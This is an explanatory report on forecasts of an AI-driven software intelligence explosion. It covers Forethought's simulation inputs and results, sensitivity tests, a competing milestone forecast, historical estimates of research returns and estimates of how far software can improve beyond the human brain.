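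### The four inputs

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
| Initial returns, r0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |

A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so the initial speed-up is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32, with a 25% chance of each. The parameter r0 has a 58% chance of being above 1. In the other 42% of runs, progress never accelerates after the initial jump.

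The evidence behind the four ranges is uneven. The range for r0 starts from data on past research, while the range for the distance to the limits involves a good deal of guesswork. Forethought knows of no good evidence on λ, one of the two numbers that determine p.

### Estimating the initial speed-up

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 that are one source for the initial speed-up. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined replacing each person at their company with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast, and estimated how long several years' worth of normal AI progress would then take.

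The interviewees' answers ranged from about 2 to 20 times the normal pace, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of normal progress, software progress would have to be ten times as fast as normal to produce that overall pace on its own. The interviewees gave higher figures when they considered separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, and those figures imply a 28-fold speed-up in software progress.

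The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One thought three years' worth of progress would take 0.3 years, a tenfold speed-up, but ten years' worth would take three or four years, a speed-up of about threefold. Another expected the speed-up to grow, from threefold over three years' worth of progress to between fivefold and tenfold over ten years' worth. The scenario didn't specify whether the AI copies would improve, so these answers are weak evidence about the feedback loop.

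The interviewers found their small sample through their professional networks, and they think it best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. In the scenario, computing power also kept growing at its recent rate, whereas the simulation holds it fixed, so the answers are probably somewhat too high for the simulation.

A simple production function gives a similar result. With the study's median values, having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel makes progress about 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3). Having researchers think 30 times faster makes progress about 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5), a larger gain because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Multiplying the two gives a 15-fold speed-up.

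In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect a fivefold speed-up from AI that matches the best human coders but still relies on people to choose the experiments. Their final estimate for AI that matches the best human researchers is a 25-fold speed-up, though one of their methods gives 417. They also asked researchers how much a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their work. From the typical answer of 40%, they derived a 21-fold speed-up for the same 30 copies at 30 times human speed.

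In one thought experiment, a company has 30 times fewer researchers, and each thinks 30 times more slowly. Someone who expects this to slow progress drastically should also expect a large speed-up from the opposite change, though the thought experiment doesn't yield a number.

Forethought chose a median of 8, lower than most of these estimates, because weaker AI systems will probably have sped up research and made some of the easiest improvements before full automation.

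### How much progress fits into a year

At least three years' worth of AI progress takes place within one year in 57% of runs, and within four months in 41%. At least ten years' worth takes place within one year in 18% of runs, and within four months in 12%. Forethought rounds these results to one significant figure and warns readers not to take any further precision seriously.

"Three years of progress" means progress at the recent overall rate, only half of which came from software. With computing power fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. A run needs 24 doublings of S within one year to count as three years of progress, and 80 to count as ten.

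For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, and another three separated that version from OpenAI's o3.

When the simulation produces a large explosion, most of it usually happens within a few months. About 70% of the runs that fit three years' worth of progress into one year (41 out of 57) also fit it into four months, which requires an average of nine times the old overall pace.

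These probabilities measure an amount of progress, not how long the acceleration lasts. A run with r fixed at 1 would pass the three-year test with any initial speed-up above six, although its progress never accelerates after the initial jump. The length of the acceleration can be calculated separately, by applying the linear rule to the sampled ranges:

| Progress made while still accelerating | Share of runs |
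|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| At least 1 OOM | 54% |
| At least 3 OOMs | 42% |
| At least 5 OOMs | 26% |
| At least 10 OOMs | under 2% |

Forethought reports that an explosion in its model will probably last for at least several orders of magnitude, but only if the explosion is defined to include the period after the peak, when progress is slowing but still fast. Progress accelerates for two or more orders of magnitude in slightly less than half of the runs.

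The study also concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before, and might be more than 10 times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. The last conclusion follows directly from the inputs, because no run starts more than 16 years' worth of progress from the limits, so none could produce 30 years' worth in one year.

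### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows how much progress the model produces in the first 12 months when one input is set to either end of its range and the others stay at their medians. These figures come from running the study's equations, and the study presents similar comparisons as graphs.

| Input | At its lowest | At its median | At its highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |
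| Initial returns (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1.0 years | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| Distance to the limits (6, 11, 16 years) | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Parallel-labour exponent (0.15, 0.3, 0.6) | 4.3 years | 4.4 years | 4.5 years |

The initial returns have the largest effect. When they are 3.6, software makes all the progress the limits allow, and when they are 0.4, it makes about one year's worth, no better than the old overall pace. The initial speed-up has the second-largest effect, but a 16-fold increase in it produces only about six times as much progress, because software that improves faster reaches low returns sooner.

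The parallel-labour exponent, p, hardly matters here because the returns to research, r, start close to 1, where each doubling of software barely changes the pace whatever p is. The exponent matters much more when r starts far from 1. The distance to the limits also matters more when returns are high, because software then gets close enough to the limits for them to slow its progress.

Lukas Finnveden, a commenter in the online discussion of Forethought's study, changed one assumption at a time to see what drives the two main probabilities. Three years of progress in one year mostly requires an initial speed-up above about six and returns to research (r) that aren't much below 1. Each condition is slightly more likely than not to hold, and a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. The limits are usually too far away to matter, and the fall in r on the way to them reduces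 the probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

Finnveden found that the probability of ten years of progress in one year is 18% if r falls linearly. It rises to 33% if r keeps its initial value until software hits the limits, and to about 60% if either software has no limits or r0 is always 3.6.

The way returns decline has little effect on the chance of three years' progress in one year, but a linear decline nearly halves the chance of ten years' progress in one year. Someone who expects returns not to fall much until late should raise their estimate for ten years' progress a lot and their estimate for three only slightly.

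### Retraining and a gradual run-up

The basic model lets software progress speed up regardless of how long it takes to train each new AI system. In a variant, the length of a training run must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, and the company uses one doubling of software efficiency to achieve each halving.

Let a be the number of times the pace doubles with each doubling of software. Then:

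without retraining: a = p(1 − 1/r)

with retraining: a ÷ (1 + |a|)

Retraining slows the fastest explosions most. With p at 0.3 and r at 2.5, it takes 6.6 software doublings to double the pace of progress, up from 5.6 without retraining. With r at 1.2, it takes 21 instead of 20, which is almost no difference. Retraining also makes the later slowdown more gradual, because the company can let training runs get longer again as progress slows.

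The other variant starts before full automation. AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress at first, and its contribution grows to the full initial speed-up over five years. Computing power grows about 4,000-fold during those years and then stops. Because the simulation starts earlier, Forethought raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 to 14 years of progress.

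| Result | Main model | With retraining | With a gradual run-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 17% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

The main model's one-year figures are one percentage point lower than the headline results, presumably because the random draws differ. Retraining changes the results by not much more than this. But the retraining variant sets no minimum length for a training run, so it tests only a mild form of the retraining problem.

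The gradual run-up nearly doubles the chance of ten years of progress in one year. This looks odd, since AI that helps earlier should leave fewer easy improvements for later. Forethought's Davidson was also surprised, and attributed the result to the changed inputs. With the original inputs, a gradual run-up would slow the explosion.

The main model and the variant adjust r by different amounts for the three OOMs of progress before full automation. The main model subtracts 0.5. In the variant, r starts at 1.7 with the limits 14 OOMs away, so the same three OOMs reduce it by only about 0.36, to 1.34. The variant therefore has higher returns than the main model after the same progress, which probably explains part of the difference.

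Davidson nevertheless thought the gradual version was probably the best of the models, because it can also represent growing computing power. Davidson estimated that if computing power kept growing at its recent rate during an explosion, that growth would add between half a year and one year of progress to each year.

### A forecast based on milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast divides the path to superintelligence into milestones instead of using r. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, with fixed hardware and no help from AI. A simulation then shortens these times according to how much AI speeds up the research.

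| Milestone | AI speed-up | Human research time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

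For the first human research time, there is a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which would make the gap zero.

The step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher would take 19 years of human research. If the speed-up grows by equal proportions from 25-fold to 250-fold as the work proceeds, the step takes about three and a half months, close to the four months between the median dates for the two milestones.

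This method also weighs harder research against a stronger workforce. The human research time grows about fivefold from each gap to the next. The AI speed-up at the start of each gap grows fivefold and then tenfold, so its growth first matches that of the research time and then exceeds it. But the milestones aren't equal steps in the software level, so these figures don't give a value of r.

Forethought roughly converts the forecast into years' worth of progress by estimating how much effective compute separates the milestones. Converted this way, the forecast has about six years' worth of progress in the first eight months and ten years' worth in 13 months. With all four inputs at their medians, Forethought's model produces only a little over three years' worth in the first eight months. Forethought estimates about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's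 median.

The two forecasts are not fully independent, since Forethought used some of Kokotajlo and Lifland's work to estimate the initial speed-up. Both depend heavily on judgement. An 80% interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human research hardly constrains the last step. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note in December 2025 saying that their forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

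They have since replaced it with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which focuses on "research taste", or how well AI chooses research directions and experiments and learns from the results. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's model, it can include a growing supply of chips. The newer model's simulations range from an explosion lasting months to one that stalls until companies add more computing power.

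The original forecast had a median of about one year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the full automation of coding, a similar milestone, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's overall estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

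### The dispute over false precision

In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's study, one critic objected that the model is far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. For example, the study estimates that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient. The critic asked why the upper figure was not 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The critic added that much of the evidence for the initial speed-up came from asking five employees to guess. The critic worried most that casual readers would see a 40-page paper with equations and a simulation and assume that strong evidence supported its forecast.

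Forethought's Davidson agreed that the estimate for learning algorithms was especially ungrounded. It covered improvements missing from the rest of the list and came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess. He also accepted that the range for the limits was probably too narrow. The authors added warnings about guesswork and deleted the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper would estimate.

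But Davidson rejected the suggestion that a simpler presentation would have produced a better forecast. The model has few inputs, and it is easy to trace how each affects the result. Writing it down lets critics replace an input they doubt and see what changes, which is how Finnveden showed what drove the main results.

Finnveden also found an arithmetic error. The study's individual guesses about how far software could surpass human learning added up to as much as 14 OOMs, but the study gave the total as 12 and then reduced it to 10. Davidson reran the simulation with 16 OOMs, which puts the farthest limits 22 years of progress away instead of 16 years. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of fitting 15 years' progress into four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

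This rerun supports both sides. The simulation made it possible to test a doubtful guess, and the three-year result held. But the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes depend largely on where the input ranges were cut off.

Another commenter doubted that more parallel copies could ever substitute for greater intelligence, since a superhuman researcher might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could. Davidson replied that the model only needs to compare small steps. If a slightly better researcher is worth three average ones, and each further step in ability speeds up research by the same proportion, the calculation works even where it would be absurd to compare a superhuman researcher directly with some number of ordinary ones. No one knows whether the steps do keep the same value, because all the data come from humans.

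Forethought raises another objection in an appendix. The simulation draws r0 and p independently, but r equals p/β, so a high p should make r high too. Forethought replies that its best evidence is about r, from the historical growth of research effort and software. If p is higher than expected, β must also be higher for r to match that history. This defence is reasonable, since historical data mainly constrain the ratio of the exponents and not their sizes.

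It doesn't cover the other inputs, though. The initial speed-up also depends on p in the production function behind the 15-fold estimate. If p is 0.6, the function gives a speed-up of at least 59, even if researchers never duplicate each other's work. But the simulation can combine a p of 0.6 with a speed-up of only 2.

High returns and a high initial speed-up could also have a common cause. If experiments need less computing power than the authors assume, extra AI labour will be more useful both at the start and later. Sampling the two together would produce more very large explosions and more very small ones. A second link works in the opposite direction, because a very large speed-up at full automation suggests that earlier AI systems had already accelerated research and used up many of the easy improvements. The authors expect more sophisticated sampling to change the main results much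 less than better estimates of the inputs would. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing data on research inputs and outputs are too poor to supply such estimates, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

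## What past research says about the size of the returns

The initial returns, r0, affect the simulation's results more than any other input. Nobody can observe them yet because AI systems have not completely taken over AI research, so researchers estimate them from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

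The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This follows from the growth law, under which software improves at a steady rate only when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software efficiency.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho apply this to computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training vision models doubled about every nine months, while the number of people publishing on deep learning for vision doubled about every 13 months. Over those ten years, efficiency doubled 13.3 times and the number of authors doubled 9.2 times, which gives an r of 13.3 / 9.2, or about 1.45.

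The same division gives very different values of r in other parts of the economy. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. Forethought cites much higher estimates of about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips that run AI, but warns that both may be somewhat too high.

The shortcut can also be badly wrong. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, became 55% more efficient each year while the number of tests on proposed changes grew by 23% a year. Dividing these rates gives an estimate of 2.4, but fitting a full model to the same history gives 0.83, which is below the threshold.

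The shortcut of dividing progress by growth in effort would give infinite returns for a team that never grows, because such a team still makes some progress. r refers to cumulative effort, which rises quickly in a young project even if the team stays the same size. The shortcut is most reliable when λ is large, but the best-fit λ for Stockfish is only 0.39.

### Five fields of software

Stockfish's developers publish frequent measurements of its playing strength and daily counts of tests. With 255 measurements, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could search for the values of λ and β that make the recorded history most probable. For each of the other four fields, they had only one average rate of improvement, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide range for r, with a median of 1 and 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and narrowed it to fit the observed growth.

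| Field | Growth in efficiency | Simple ratio | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Probability that r is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | about 88% |
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 5 to 25% |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 5 to 25% |
| Logic solvers | doubles every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | under 5% |
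| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 25 to 50% |

The interval and probability for chess are based on the published standard error of 0.15 and an assumed normal distribution. The other probabilities follow from the published percentiles.

Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, because chess has the best data, and treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion. But the chess data measure effort by counting tests, which is closer to measuring computing power for experiments than researchers' labour. Chess programmers also work on a much narrower problem than AI researchers do. The result shows that returns in software can be below 1, but it is limited evidence about whether they are below 1 in AI.

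The highest estimate, for logic solvers, has the weakest basis. These programs look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. According to its summary, another paper found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho combined that finding with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance to get a two-year doubling time for the solvers.

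Vision and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) are the closest of the five to modern AI research. Their central estimates are about 1.4 and 1.6. For each, the model gives a probability between 5% and 25% that progress would never accelerate.

Forethought also gives a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median rate of improvement across many classes of algorithm was 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year. The ratio of these two rates suggests an r of about 4.

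This figure is fragile because nearly half of the classes hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in under a year. The median falls close to the boundary between the classes that improved and those that did not, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have put it near zero.

Forethought's overall best guess in that review is that r is between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of chips. The geometric midpoint of the lower range is 1.

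### Language models and the companies that build them

Ho and Whitfill extended the same Bayesian method to language models, the technology most likely to automate AI research. They measured effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models.

Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals for the returns in three subfields. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two run from 0.73 to 2.09, with a fifth of the interval's length below 1, and from 0.38 to 2.71, with just over a quarter below 1. These fractions are not probabilities, but both intervals include 1, so the data for those two subfields are consistent with returns above or below 1.

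Even when the whole interval for returns is above 1, the duration remains very uncertain. If returns fall linearly as software approaches its effective limits, progress would keep accelerating for 7% of the distance to those limits if returns start at the bottom of this interval, and for 69% if they start at the top.

These results don't provide much independent confirmation of the earlier ones. Ho worked on both studies, and both took their counts from the same database of publications. Forethought's figure for vision also comes from the earlier study.

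Paper counts omit the computing power that researchers use, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They treated research effort as a weighted combination of compute and labour:

r = growth of software ÷ (compute weight × growth of compute + labour weight × growth of labour)

OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. The compute weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. That puts compute at 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, adding their shares in the company and including a broader set of research costs raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use 67%. If the two weights add up to one:

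r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The estimate of r hardly depends on the weight (59% gives 0.99 and 75% gives 0.93) but depends much more on how quickly effort grew. An r of 1.9 implies that effort less than doubled each year, while the company figures imply that it more than tripled. Measuring effort by one company's resources instead of by papers therefore halves the estimate for the same technology.

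Neither measure is clearly better. OpenAI's staff build on academic research, and academic labour and compute have probably grown more slowly than the company's. Including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But ideas from outside the leading companies may matter less, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models.

Both estimates also cover a period when compute was growing. If chips are fixed and labour has a weight of one-third, r falls to a third of its historical value. The language-model estimate drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and every other central estimate in the study also falls below 1. This is Ho and Whitfill's baseline case, not their forecast. Regressions on how well labour can replace compute produce opposite results depending on how they treat large experiments.

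### How Davidson gets from 1.4 to 1.2

The median r0 of 1.2 in Forethought's simulation looks close to the historical figure for vision, but Davidson reached it through five large adjustments that nearly cancel out. The last column of the table shows what r0 would be if only one adjustment were left out. In that column, the final adjustment is a cut of about 30%, because under the linear rule r falls by the same fraction whatever its starting value.

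| Adjustment | Change | Estimate afterwards | Final r0 without this adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | | 1.4 | |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| No new hardware scales to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Easy improvements used up before automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

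The first adjustment converts training efficiency into research labour. Davidson estimated how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be worth as much as the capability gained from one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. He settled on 2, giving more weight to the experiments.

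This is the most influential upward adjustment, and the evidence for it is indirect. Using 1.7 instead of 2 would lower r0 to about 1.0, while using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5, so the choice between Davidson's two sources can determine whether progress accelerates.

The second adjustment covers methods that improve a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding, which the vision data leave out. Forethought cites an analysis in which one such method often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. But these gains applied to particular kinds of task, and they may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Davidson guessed that the adjustment should be between 1 and 2.

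Another problem with the adjustment is that it adds progress without adding the people who produced it. This is correct only if effort on these methods grew no faster than the number of vision researchers, but that effort may well have grown faster because it started from almost nothing.

The third adjustment allows for compute that no longer grows. Davidson made it small because the most informative experiments often need about as much compute as training a leading model. Leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies could not run more such experiments each year even when compute was growing. Holding the supply constant would therefore matter less than it seems. A second reason is that improvements made after training need little compute.

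For this adjustment, Davidson cuts r by a quarter, but Forethought's review halves it, and Ho and Whitfill cut it by two-thirds. With the other adjustments unchanged, halving r would give an r0 of 0.8, and cutting it by two-thirds would give about 0.5.

The fourth adjustment is for algorithms that only work on larger computers. Each increase in scale has let researchers find easy improvements that nobody could have found before, and a fixed stock of chips would end this. To estimate the effect, Davidson compared two measurements of progress in computer vision. Epoch AI found a doubling every nine months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found one every 16 months.

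This adjustment has the most direct basis in data of the five, but part of the gap between the two estimates could come from their different methods and periods. OpenAI's figure covers 2012 to 2019, and Epoch AI's covers 2012 to 2022. Even before any other adjustment, using OpenAI's doubling time with the same growth in authors would lower the simple ratio for vision from 1.45 to about 0.8.

The last adjustment depends on three judgements: the linear rule, the distance to the limits, and how much software improves before AI takes over.

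Keeping only the upward adjustments would give an r of 4, and keeping only the downward ones would give about 0.4. The simulation's range for r0, from 0.4 to 3.6, is almost the same. This range is wide enough to reflect the disagreement over the adjustments, but the median of 1.2 is too uncertain to show whether returns are above or below 1.

Leaving out a single adjustment also changes the duration a great deal. If returns fall linearly, progress would accelerate for 17% of the distance to the limits when r0 is 1.2, but for 53% without the adjustment for hardware scale. Without the adjustment for capability, progress would never accelerate after the initial jump.

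### What the historical data cannot separate

The initial estimate of r, before these adjustments, is doubtful, mainly because nobody knows whose work to count. In the vision example, the number of authors doubled every 13 months, so it grew almost 600-fold in ten years. Few people used deep learning for vision in 2012, so the count started very low. If the relevant workforce also included older vision researchers and people in neighbouring fields, it would have grown more slowly. With 100-fold growth, r would be 2.0 instead of 1.45.

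Ideas often come from those neighbouring fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. Language models use them, but the idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only language papers would miss that work, but counting all vision papers would include many that never helped language models.

Counting authors also gives every researcher equal weight. If a growing field attracts weaker researchers, effective effort grows more slowly than the count and the true r is higher than estimated. If better tools make researchers more productive, effective effort grows faster than the count and the true r is lower.

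Growing compute probably biases the estimates upward. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, and Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, estimates that count only researchers as an input attribute to them progress that depended partly on hardware.

Chan and colleagues add that some software improvements give large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more with a lot of training compute than with a little. Its measured benefit therefore rose as companies bought more chips, even though the design was already known. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than estimates based on the historical record.

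Such data also make it hard to show that research effort drives progress at all. In the US productivity data, effort and output rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. The 67 years of data held only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. *Estimating Idea Production* could not rule out that the measured effort had no effect on productivity.

The chess data show a statistically significant effect, but it is uncertain whether more tests improve the program or developers run more tests when they expect improvement. For the other fields, a single growth rate is too little data to test the model. The intervals for those fields assume that the growth law is correct, so they understate the real uncertainty.

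The measures of software also have problems. A single average rate doesn't show changes in pace, and Ho and Whitfill think progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The vision data measure how much computation training takes, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a program needs to learn, so neither measures the software level S itself.

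The cost of running a trained model is closer to S, and it may have improved much faster. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains some of this drop. But if software alone had produced even a 9-fold annual gain, the estimate from OpenAI's growth would be about 1.9 instead of 0.96.

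Using intelligence as the measure of output could instead lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

Even a perfect historical estimate of r might not apply to an intelligence explosion. Economists developed the growth law for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years.

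### The case for experiments

More elaborate statistics cannot separate the effects of people and compute when both grew at the same time. The experiments that Ho and Whitfill call for could, because an experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed.

One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much software progress each makes. If those with small budgets find nearly as many improvements, a fixed stock of chips would slow research only a little. If they find far fewer, the reduction in r should be large. The results would directly inform Davidson's third adjustment, where existing estimates of the reduction range from a quarter to two-thirds.

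Another proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If small runs predict the results of large ones well, AI researchers could make progress with many small experiments; otherwise, they would need a large run to test each important idea. Such tests could also show which past improvements depended on scale, which would be a better basis for the fourth adjustment than comparing two doubling times.

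Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data. Existing studies analyse published models, whose developers often changed the algorithm and the data together. To separate the two effects, researchers could train models with the same algorithm on older and newer data, then with older and newer algorithms on the same data.

If data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. But it would still be possible, because AI systems could improve data by checking and filtering it, writing more varied problems or building better environments for reinforcement learning.

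Experiments have limits too. Testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest models requires enough compute to train one, so only a few organisations could do it. A randomised trial with human researchers would also cover a much smaller range of labour than an explosion would. It might show what happens when a researcher has half as much compute, but not what happens when a million AI researchers share the same chips.

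AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI developers to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. These figures would replace the guesses behind the 67% weight and could track how it changes as automation increases. They would not measure how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth, and changing that assumption alone can move r0 from 0.6 to 1.2.

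## How far software can improve, and how returns fall on the way

Data on past research can narrow down the initial returns. It is harder to estimate how far software is from its effective limits and how returns will fall on the way, because nobody has observed AI software reach those limits. Researchers instead rely on comparisons with the human brain and other technologies.

### From AI training to human learning

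Forethought gets its range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude by adding the gap between AI training and human learning to the gap between human learning and the best possible learning.

A human brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to take over AI research will need 10^28 operations of training and will then do as much as a human expert with the same computing power. Its training would use 10,000 times as much computation as a human's learning, or 4 orders of magnitude more. Both numbers are uncertain, so Forethought uses a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

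Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025), a rough research note, assumes a larger training run of 10^29 operations. That widens the gap with the brain to 5 OOMs and puts the central estimate of the total at about 12 OOMs. By the same arithmetic, an AI that needed 10^26 operations would be 2 OOMs behind the brain. A company that automates research with very efficient software would therefore have less room to improve that software than one that does so through an enormous training run.

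Both estimates cover only training efficiency. Other gains, such as cheaper ways to run a trained model, could add to the total.

### Beyond the human brain

Forethought estimates the gap between human learning and the best possible learning by listing seven ways to improve on the brain and guessing how much each could contribute.

| Possible improvement | Guessed gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
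| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven together | | 4 to 14 |

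The largest guess is the only one that starts from a measured law. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation when it trains on about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, or adjustable numbers. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role to parameters, but it takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if we count one per second. That is about two million times too little by the language-model rule. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a smaller brain with far more experience could perform as well with about 30,000 times less training computation, a gain of 4.5 OOMs. Evolution could not produce such a brain because it would need thousands of years to learn, and animals don't live that long.

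The brain may not follow the same law as language models, though, and one piece of data per second is a rough convention. AI developers also already use far more data per parameter than the brain does, so an algorithm would gain the 4.5 OOMs only if it did the same and also learned as much from each example as the brain does. No one yet knows how to build such an algorithm.

The other guesses have less support, because they are based on advantages AI has over humans that don't imply a particular number. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day learning relevant material, and probably much less. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse can adjust only to its neighbours, whereas the usual training method for AI updates a whole network at once. AI copies could also share their internal states directly instead of explaining their thoughts in words.

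Forethought lowers the top of the range from 14 to 10 OOMs because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. For example, a learner with excellent material needs less of it, so more data and better data are partly substitutes. Similarly, an algorithm free of biological constraints might already include most of what the best human genes could offer.

This reduction lowers the middle of the range as well as removing an unlikely extreme. If the seven gains were independent, and every value in each range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total would average 9 OOMs and rarely exceed 11. The midpoint of the 4 to 10 range is 7. Overlap between the gains would have to account for about two OOMs to justify the difference, and Forethought doesn't estimate that overlap separately.

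Data accounts for as much as 8.5 of the 14 OOMs, which weakens the estimate if good data is hard to make. One commenter on the study pointed out that much recent progress came from using existing internet text, and that AI researchers cannot discover more of it. They could generate new data, but Forethought acknowledges that this might take a lot of computing power, which earlier progress did not require.

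Another critic argued that evolution has already optimised the first year or two of human learning about as well as it can. Even if that is right, it leaves room for large gains in later learning, and the argument doesn't address the shortage of data relative to the brain's size.

Several arguments suggest that the limits of software are well above human level, but don't establish how far above. Forethought's earlier report on the intelligence explosion notes that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, so it would be a coincidence if the limit were only slightly above us. A participant in a related online discussion argued that the very best researchers may be ten times better than merely excellent ones at choosing and interpreting experiments, although their brains are almost the same size and their experience is similar. If such small differences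 matter that much, it should be possible to build researchers far better than any human. However, some of the gap may come from luck or better resources.

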